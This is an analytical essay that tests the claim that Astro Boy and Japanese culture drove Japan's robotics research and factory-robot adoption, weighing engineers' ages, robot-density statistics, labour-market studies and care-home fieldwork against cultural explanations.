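Fictional robots have inspired researchers outside Japan too. In a 2009 survey of robotics research quoted by Kemiksiz, Asada and colleagues write that robot heroes have motivated many researchers, and they name *Star Wars* in the United States alongside *Astro Boy* in Japan. If American engineers also had friendly robots on film, Atom might explain what Japanese roboticists dreamed of building, but not why there were so many of them.

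### How old were the engineers?

Dates are a better test of Atom's influence than memories, because the comic cannot have influenced the childhood of anyone who was already an adult when it came out. Atom appeared in 1951, in a magazine that Krebs says was aimed at boys of ten to fifteen, and reached television in 1963.

Ichiro Kato, who started the Wabot project at Waseda University in 1973, was too old to have grown up with Atom. Kemiksiz heard his story from a professor who had studied under him. As a young man during the war, Kato was interested in the philosophy of mind, but he knew that philosophy students would end up at the front, so he chose electrical engineering. If he was at least 17 when the war ended in 1945, he was at least 23 when Atom appeared and 35 when the television series began. Kemiksiz doesn't vouch for every detail of the story, but Kato was certainly a working engineer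 before Atom reached the screen. In the 1960s he was developing artificial limbs.

The table compares him with typical members of Atom's first audiences. It assumes that the first television viewers were between six and ten.

| | 1951: comic begins | 1963: television series begins | 1973: Wabot project begins | 1980: factory robots spread | 1986: Honda's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichiro Kato | 23 or older | 35 or older | 45 or older | 52 or older | 58 or older |
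| First readers | 10–15 | 22–27 | 32–37 | 39–44 | 45–50 |
| First viewers | not yet born | 6–10 | 16–20 | 23–27 | 29–33 |

*Recent Trends and Future of Hitachi Robots* (1984), an article in Hitachi's technical journal, says that people call 1980 the first year of factory robots' spread. The television audience was just leaving university then, so it can't have designed the robots that were already going into factories. Japanese companies had begun making industrial robots in the late 1960s. The comic's first readers were between 28 and 33 in 1969, so some of them could have worked on those early robots, but the managers who decided to build them would usually have been older.

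Academic research also began too early for the television audience to have started it. The Robotics Society of Japan's *The aim and editorial policy of "History of Robotics Research and Development of Japan"* describes an archive of the field's notable work that includes a study of finger function from 1964, only a year after the series began.

The test has limits. Kato didn't build the Wabot alone, and a graduate student who joined him in 1973 at 24 would have been 14 in 1963. Adults also read comics, as the shelf at Honda shows. But if Atom drew anyone into the field, it was probably the people who joined after its founders had established it. A good example is Hitoshi Matsubara, an artificial intelligence researcher who gave a talk at the festival No Maps (2018) on Atom as a target for his profession. He was born in 1959, turned four the year the series began, and finished his doctorate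 in 1986. Honda's younger engineers would have been about the same age. So the Astro Boy effect is plausible for ASIMO, doubtful for the Wabot and very unlikely for the first factory robots.

### Most fictional robots were not like Atom

A 1981 survey that Schodt cites in *Inside the Robot Kingdom* also makes the effect harder to believe in. In it, 73 per cent of robot works featured giant machines under human control. Krebs, who repeats the figure, notes that such stories had multiplied since the 1970s. A child of ten in 1981 was therefore much more likely to find a new story about a piloted or remote-controlled war machine than one about a robot boy with a conscience. If children grew up to build the robots they had read about, that generation should have wanted to build robots they could pilot.

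Some Japanese engineers did draw on fictional robots. Toyota's I-foot, a walking machine shown at the 2005 Expo, carries its pilot in its chest, an idea its chief engineer, Soya Takagi, took from *Gundam*. Yutaka Izubuchi, an artist known for the giant police robots of the series *Patlabor*, designed the look of HRP-2, a humanoid that a national research institute developed with Kawada Industries. The project team said it had brought him in to make the robot look friendly. Krebs finds this odd, since HRP-2 looks like a military robot and has horn-like projections on its helmet.

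These cases are better evidence of influence than childhood memories, because in each one a particular design came from a particular series. They also show that the influence was narrow. Izubuchi designed HRP-2's shell, but the decision to develop a humanoid came before he was hired.

The best-known Japanese humanoids turned out more like Atom than like Gundam. Kemiksiz calls them "boybots". ASIMO and Pepper, a talking robot made by the telecommunications company SoftBank, have no official gender. But children at ASIMO's demonstrations called it "ASIMO-kun", the form used for boys, and every Japanese person Kemiksiz asked said that Pepper was a boy. One student explained that Pepper was annoying and always wanted attention, while Japanese girls were "good" kids. However, a visiting researcher who had worked with Pepper in Europe insisted that it was a girl.

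### Other reasons to build a humanoid

Wagner believes that Atom's influence began with the post-war setting, not with a story putting an idea into children's heads. Readers wanted to rebuild the country and overcome the defeat through science, and they projected these hopes onto Atom. Newspapers kept the image alive as a symbol of Japanese inventiveness, and roboticists did so because it gave their profession a popular mascot. Atom became what Wagner calls a *Leitbild*, or guiding image, for robots as friends of humanity.

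Wagner's account fits the dates better than the Astro Boy effect does, because a guiding image can influence adults. Someone who had never read the comic could still use Atom to explain a project to a minister or a board of directors. The engineer Hiroaki Kitano made almost the same point in Yonezawa's book, arguing that new robots would struggle to find a place in society without a cultural idea to introduce them. But Wagner's account is hard to test. If Atom counts as a guiding image whenever a roboticist mentions him, no roboticist's statement could count against the theory.

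The history of Japanese humanoids can also be told with Atom in a minor role. In the 1920s, decades before he appeared, the biologist Makoto Nishimura built Gakutensoku, an artificial human with an affable manner. Mori studied how people react to robots and artificial hands and described the uncanny valley in 1970. Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, who makes lifelike androids, later turned to psychology and cognitive science to make them less uncanny. All three tried to remove whatever might frighten people and to add what their own society found reassuring. Their work suggests that an interest in human emotion and thought drove the field. But three inventors over eighty years are a small sample, and such an interest doesn't rule out Atom's influence. An engineer who wanted to reassure Japanese users in the 1990s had Atom as an obvious model of a friendly robot.

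Kemiksiz's fieldwork suggests the same. She spent nine months in a robotics laboratory in the Kanto region, around Tokyo, and followed robotics events in Japan for several years. The roboticists she met had entered the field for different reasons and by different routes. Science fiction had influenced some of them, notably Ishiguro, but he was thinking mainly of films and says he is more interested in humans than in robots. Surprisingly few were interested in robots for their own sake. The head of the laboratory, a mechanical engineer by training, had spent years at a brain science institute because he wanted to understand intelligence. Ichiro Kato, the reluctant engineer, had advised him to study the robot's *kokoro*, a word for both heart and mind.

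Kemiksiz calls Atom's influence on Japanese robotics immense and finds him almost everywhere in the field's popular science books and academic literature. But in her fieldwork, which she says is far from representative, she watched people at work rather than asking how they came to robotics, and the motive she mostly saw was curiosity about human beings. Asada expresses the same motive in his tribute to Atom.

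### Umetani's complaint

Yoji Umetani, an emeritus professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, made one of the most emphatic statements of Atom's influence, and he meant it as criticism. He wrote in 2005 that the "Astro Boy dream" drives and guides Japanese robotics. Leading researchers, he said, had dreamed of Atom since middle school and were convinced that there would be no robotics without stories and novels. Wagner opens her article with this passage as one view among many, but it comes from a book whose title raises the question of whether today's robot researchers are the modern makers of *karakuri*, the mechanical dolls of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries.

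He complained that university researchers were following their own dreams with little or no regard for use, while practical work went on separately in industry. The few robots fit to be shown appeared mainly at events, as the dolls once had, and he considered ASIMO a prime example. Hirohiko Arai, a roboticist at a government laboratory, had described the same split a few years earlier. In *History, Philosophy and Sociology of Robotics*, Arai said that the gap between industry and academic research had long been at a critical stage. Large companies had been pulling out of unprofitable robot businesses since the bubble economy burst, and he had heard of no new industry growing out of robotics research, even as academic papers multiplied and the media were full of humanoids and robot pets.

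Kemiksiz had a similar view of the machines in 2019. Asked what humanoid robots were good for at the time, she answered "not much". The only robots she had seen work almost flawlessly were in a car factory, and they were not humanoid. Broken robots lay around the laboratories, still to be repaired.

If Umetani was right about the waste, the case for Atom's influence is stronger, since people who spend decades on machines with no practical use must have some other reason. But a company can have a commercial reason to build a useless robot. Wagner notes that ASIMO served mainly to promote Honda's image, and in 2011 the company's online shop was selling 112 ASIMO products, including towels and soft toys. The research also led to prototypes of a walking aid and a motorized unicycle. Umetani's complaint applies least to the robots that first made Japan a Robot Kingdom. These were welding and assembly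 arms, which paid for themselves and looked nothing like Atom.

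## Do robot stories explain why Japan took to factory robots?

Whatever motivated the engineers, factories also had to buy the welding and assembly robots, and workers had to tolerate them. Japan's factories adopted robots earlier and in greater numbers than factories in any other large country. Schodt and the science journalist Takashi Tachibana explain this differently.

Schodt's explanation in *Inside the Robot Kingdom* is mostly about jobs. According to Krebs's summary, the firms that brought in robots in the 1980s employed people for life and had cooperative unions and well-educated workers, and the country had full employment. Workers whose tasks went to robots kept a job, often a more skilled one, so they had little reason to see robots as competitors. Schodt also points to a favourable attitude to technology, rooted in Japan's history, and to Shinto, the native religion, which allows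 that objects may have spirits. Another cause, which Moravec took from the book, is that Japan had skipped the terrible early stages of the industrial revolution.

In a 2003 passage that Krebs quotes, Tachibana writes that "thanks to Astro Boy" Japan became one of the world's most robot-friendly nations, and that its workers "raised few objections" to industrial robots. Schodt credits job security instead, which implies that workers who feared for their jobs would have resisted robots however much they had loved Astro Boy as children. Tachibana's explanation implies that job guarantees hardly mattered. It also fits older workers less well, since a welder who was fifty in 1980 was 21 when the comic began.

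### How the robots arrived

In 1966 Joseph Engelberger, whose American company Unimation made the first industrial robots, lectured in Tokyo to about 700 executives, who asked questions for two hours. Kawasaki Robotics' *The Day Industrial Robots Were Introduced in Japan* attributes the turnout to a serious labour shortage in a fast-growing economy. Kawasaki's aircraft company was interested partly because it wanted a product to replace the machines it built for the declining textile industry. It bought a licence from Unimation in 1968 and finished the first Japanese-made robot, the Kawasaki-Unimate 2000, the next year. Kawasaki Robotics gives the price as 12 million yen, about 33 years of a new graduate's starting pay, which was then 30,000 yen a month.

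Kawasaki Heavy Industries' company history, *Kawasaki's Robotics*, describes the boom and the shortage of young workers, then adds that *Astro Boy* and other positive images "are also said to have worked favorably" in making robots familiar. Although a robot maker has good reason to welcome the association with Astro Boy, the history treats him as a secondary influence and reports that influence only as hearsay.

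The labour shortage explains the executives' interest better than it explains the later growth in robot numbers. Hasegawa (1974), in *Analysis and Classification of Industrial Robot Characteristics*, counted only about 1,500 robots on Japanese production lines, though more than 50 firms were making them. During the 1970s, electric motors and microprocessors replaced the hydraulic drives of the American design. Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science attributes the market's take-off in 1980 to this change and to the push for automation by car and electronics companies.

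### How many were really robots?

Comparisons from those years exaggerated Japan's robot numbers because the Japanese industry association counted manual manipulators, which a person operates, and fixed-sequence machines, which repeat one set routine. The U.S. International Trade Commission left both out of the study it began in 1983 because Americans did not class them as robots.

In *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, Tani (1987) removed both kinds from the Japanese figures and divided each country's total by its manufacturing workforce. The table gives the resulting number of robots per thousand workers.

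| | 1974 | 1980 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.08 | 1.26 | 5.55 |
| Sweden | 0.13 | 1.31 | 3.57 |
| West Germany | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| United States | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The broad definition exaggerated Japan's lead, but the lead was real. Even after the correction, Japan had 93,000 robots by 1985 and America had 20,000, which gave Japan about seven times as many per worker. Some of Japan's were still fairly simple machines, but its factories had received about 65,500 of the more advanced types since 1978, more than three times the American total.

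The table shows that Sweden had more robots per worker than Japan until 1980, though it had neither Shinto nor a national robot hero. Tani warns that one big company's purchases can distort the figure for a small country. Even so, a country clearly did not need Japan's stories to adopt robots early.

Tani also found that robot use was growing in much the same way in the other large countries as in Japan. A model in which robots per worker grew by 47 per cent a year in every country fitted the data closely, with the United States a little over four years behind Japan and Britain more than seven. Suspicion of robots could still partly explain why American factories were slow to adopt them in the late 1970s. But from 1980 American factories added robots about as fast as Japanese ones did, which is hard to reconcile with a deep cultural aversion.

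### Wages, prices and jobs

Tani's own explanation is the cost of labour. Among seven countries in 1984, those with higher wages had more robots, and wages accounted for about four-fifths of the variation. When he added the United States, which had the highest wages but few robots, the share fell to under a fifth. He blamed that year's strong dollar, which he said made American wages look too high. He may be right, but his explanation is weak because it has to leave out the largest of only eight countries.

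His figures on what the robots did are better evidence. Relative to its workforce, Japan had over twice as many welding robots as the European countries, but over twenty times as many assembly robots, most of them in the electrical and electronics industry. A general fondness for robots should have raised both numbers by a similar factor. The gap fits a simpler explanation, that Japan had a large electronics industry with many small parts to assemble.

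The best economic study of the adoption is *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022). It uses the industry association's sales records from 1978 to 2017, which give the number and value of the robots sold, and so their price. Welding robots became much cheaper and assembly robots less so, so makers of cars and other vehicles gained more than makers of electrical goods. The economists built a price index for each industry, weighted by the kinds of robot it had used at the start, and then compared industries whose robots had become much cheaper with those whose robots had not.

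The economists found that a 1 per cent fall in the price of robots raised the number of robots by 1.54 per cent and employment by 0.44 per cent. Robots took over some tasks, but they cut costs so much that firms sold more and needed more people for the rest of the work. A rise in demand for robots might itself have moved prices, so the economists repeated the analysis with export prices, and again without the car and electrical industries, which buy the most robots. The result held in both cases.

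The study shows that price mattered a great deal within Japan, where everyone had the same comics and the same religion. It does not test the effect of culture, and it cannot explain why Japan started before other countries, since robots became cheaper for foreign buyers too. Its employment estimates also help explain why workers didn't object. In local labour markets, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 per cent, while the corresponding American estimate, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, was a fall of 1.6 per cent. If both are right, Japanese workers had less to fear from robots than Americans did, regardless of the stories they had read as children. That supports at least what Schodt says about job security in the factories.

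Schodt was also struck by how little American managers understood Japan's obsession with quality control. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* lends his remark some support. Mansfield found that when Japanese firms introduced a product, they put much more emphasis than American firms on tooling, equipment and manufacturing facilities, while the Americans put more into marketing. In robotics, the Japanese advantage seemed to grow as work moved closer to the market. Companies that put such emphasis on manufacturing were likely buyers of robots.

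The later history of the robots fits poorly with Tachibana's argument. Adachi and colleagues show that the number of robots per Japanese worker rose sharply in the 1980s, levelled off, and began to fall after the mid-1990s. They attribute the fall to ageing machines that firms did not replace, a shrinking manufacturing sector and poor returns on investment. Newspapers and companies celebrated Atom's birthday in 2003, during this decline.

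### Shinto and the mechanical dolls

A centuries-old religion is a poor explanation for a change that took fifteen years. It might still have made the change easier by giving the Japanese a friendlier idea of robots. If so, the stories they told before Astro Boy should already show this friendlier view.

Ito finds that Japan's fictional robots before the war differed little from European ones such as those in *R.U.R.* or Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*. The novelist Juza Unno invented Mister F., an enemy weapon whose Russian maker never misses a chance to belittle the Japanese. Ito reads the robot as a symbol of Japan's inferiority in science. Unno also invented Annette, an artificial girl of synthetic tissue with the face of an angel, who appeared in 1937. She is one of a series of creatures independent enough to replace humanity one day. The one likeable exception was Tankuro, the hero of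 a comic that ran from 1934 to 1936. He is a black iron ball with a samurai's topknot who produces swords, cannon and a propeller from eight holes in his body. But Ito isn't certain that he is a robot rather than a man in armour, and says that robots of the time could be like people only in nonsense comedy and children's tales. Shinto was as much a part of Japan in 1937 as in 1951, so it can't explain the difference between Annette and Atom.

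Schodt starts his history of Japanese robots with mechanical dolls, which raises a similar problem. In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014), Šabanović calls the link between dolls and robots an invented tradition, a recent practice that people present as age-old. She writes that the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity until people revived them in the 1960s to answer the charge that Japan's technology came from abroad.

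Šabanović saw this tradition invoked at the 2005 Expo in Aichi, where the organizers displayed dolls at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion as forerunners of the roughly one hundred robots at the fair. The economics ministry was then planning an industry of "partner robots" for the general public. The designer of Paro, a robot baby seal that comforts old people, told her that it continued the craftsmanship of his home town, Nanto. Each Paro comes with a birth certificate from the town, and workers assemble it on the site of an old silk mill. Šabanović interviewed 25 researchers at sixteen laboratories, besides those at the institute where she was staying. They generally brought up culture without being asked. Knowing that she was comparing Japan with the United States may have encouraged them, though she found the same concerns in their publications.

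This shows that roboticists use tradition to make their machines welcome. The appeal may still work, since an invented tradition can persuade people as well as a real one. But the dolls were revived in the 1960s, at about the same time as the first factory robots appeared, so their revival can hardly count as an ancient habit of mind that prepared people to accept the robots.

The claim about the industrial revolution is no stronger, because Japan had a long industrial past before Atom. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) develop the claim at more length in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* They argue that machines made European workers' lives so much worse that the Luddites smashed them, whereas Japan was rather undeveloped until the 1950s and industrialized as living conditions improved. But Japan was building aircraft carriers in the 1920s, so its factory workers did not first encounter industrial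 machinery in the prosperous 1950s.

### Do the Japanese like robots more?

All these explanations depend on the Japanese being unusually fond of robots. In 2009, Karl MacDorman, who studies humanlike robots, and his colleagues tested staff at a Japanese and an American university and could not establish a difference. Barthelmess and Furbach report this result but suggest that highly educated people may have been the wrong ones to ask. Šabanović cites the same research, along with a 2005 comparison by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, to challenge the belief that the Japanese public is uniquely accepting of robots.

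Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the attitudes of professors in 2009 are a poor guide to those of welders in 1980. The objection about education is fair. But the cultural explanation still lacks the evidence it most needs, that Japanese people were fonder of robots than people elsewhere were.

Businesses had their own reasons to talk about Japan's affection for robots. Krebs reports that in 2001 Satoshi Amagai, who ran the Sony subsidiary that sold the robot dog AIBO, told an interviewer that Japan was lucky to have had a positive image of robots through manga and animation. He was explaining why people bought toys, which is a more believable use of the theory than Tachibana's, because a customer choosing a robot pet has more reason to think of a cartoon than a factory manager comparing the cost of a robot with a wage bill.

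### Friendly robots in care homes

Governments have promoted the friendly robot too. *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, by Shibe and Tebble, reviews the 2018 book of that name by Robertson, the anthropologist who compared Tezuka's rules with Asimov's. Her main example is Innovation 25, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's 2007 plan, which described a Japan of 2025 where humanoid robots lived with families, did the housework and looked after the old. Robertson argues that the advanced technology served traditional values. The plan offered robots as an answer to low marriage and birth rates while neglecting day-care centres, which would have let more women work outside the home. She also notes that local authorities have entered Paro and Atom in family registries or given them residency papers, while people of Korean descent whose families have lived in Japan for generations lack the same standing.

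The reviewers admire the book but raise two objections that matter here. They say Robertson sometimes generalizes about how "the Japanese" see the world and focuses on the government at the expense of other voices. The government evidently doesn't think the public's love of robots is enough, since it has to campaign for them.

Care homes offer a good test of the theory. Care robots are designed to be gentle and appealing, so if stories like Atom's had prepared people for robots, they should have been easier to accept than welding arms. The anthropologist James Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, much of it at a care home he calls Sakura, which he describes in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) reviews his findings. Staff had to wheel Hug, a machine for lifting people, to each resident, and it blocked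 rooms and corridors. It also ended much of the joking and gossip that went with lifting by hand. Some of the staff felt that using it was disrespectful to the residents and belittled their own work. Every robot Wright studied added to the staff's work, and the home eventually returned them.

Paro did better. One woman with dementia grew so attached to the seal that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room. Some carers thought this was good for her, while others worried that she was withdrawing from people. Hundt, a roboticist, thinks Wright took too little account of how the woman herself may have felt, and points to research in which Paro calmed residents and helped them to socialize.

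A single home can't represent the whole country. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021) describes an economic study of nursing homes in 2017. Homes were more likely to have robots in prefectures that subsidized them, and the researchers used the subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from other differences between homes. Adopting robots doubled the number of care workers on part-time or temporary contracts and did not significantly change the number of regular staff. Robots may have made the work light enough for more people to do, or, as Wright's account would suggest, they may have created more of it. Either way, subsidies clearly affected whether homes bought robots, as prices had for factories.

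### Schodt's forecasts

In the preface he updated in 2023, Schodt wrote that in industrial robots, "in both number and application, Japan today remains a global leader". Japan is still a leader in number, with 450,500 at work in 2024, more than any country except China, according to The Robot Report. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China had about 2 million, roughly four and a half times as many.

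Japan has slipped further in new installations. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, reports that Japanese factories installed 36,219 robots in 2025, down 19 per cent. The United States installed almost 38,500 and overtook Japan for second place. China installed 354,000, or 59 per cent of the world total, and Chinese makers supplied more than half of the robots installed there. The federation does not expect a major recovery in Japan soon. Japan no longer leads in robots per worker either. In 1985 it had more than six times West Germany's rate, but The Robot Report now gives it 446 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, just behind Germany's 449 and far behind South Korea's 1,220.

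Schodt's forecast about friendly robots is harder to judge because it was conditional. He told Ervin-Gore in 2002 that if any country managed to create "friendly, cute, helpful robots", it would be Japan, so he would not be wrong if every country failed. The industry was doubtful at the time. In its *Summary Report on Technology Strategy for Creating a "Robot Society"*, published a year earlier, the Japan Robot Association noted a consumer boom in humanoid and entertainment robots, but said that manufacturers distrusted robotics research because the promised markets had never appeared.

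The robot seal Paro is the best support for Schodt's expectation that Japan would build friendly, helpful robots. By 2014 about 2,000 had been sold in Japan, and people were using it in thirty countries, according to Šabanović. That is a small success, but Paro cannot lift, carry or clean, so it falls short of the helper Schodt had in mind. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial policy and directs its AI research towards physical machines, so Japan now has a much larger rival in building the robots Schodt expected it to make.
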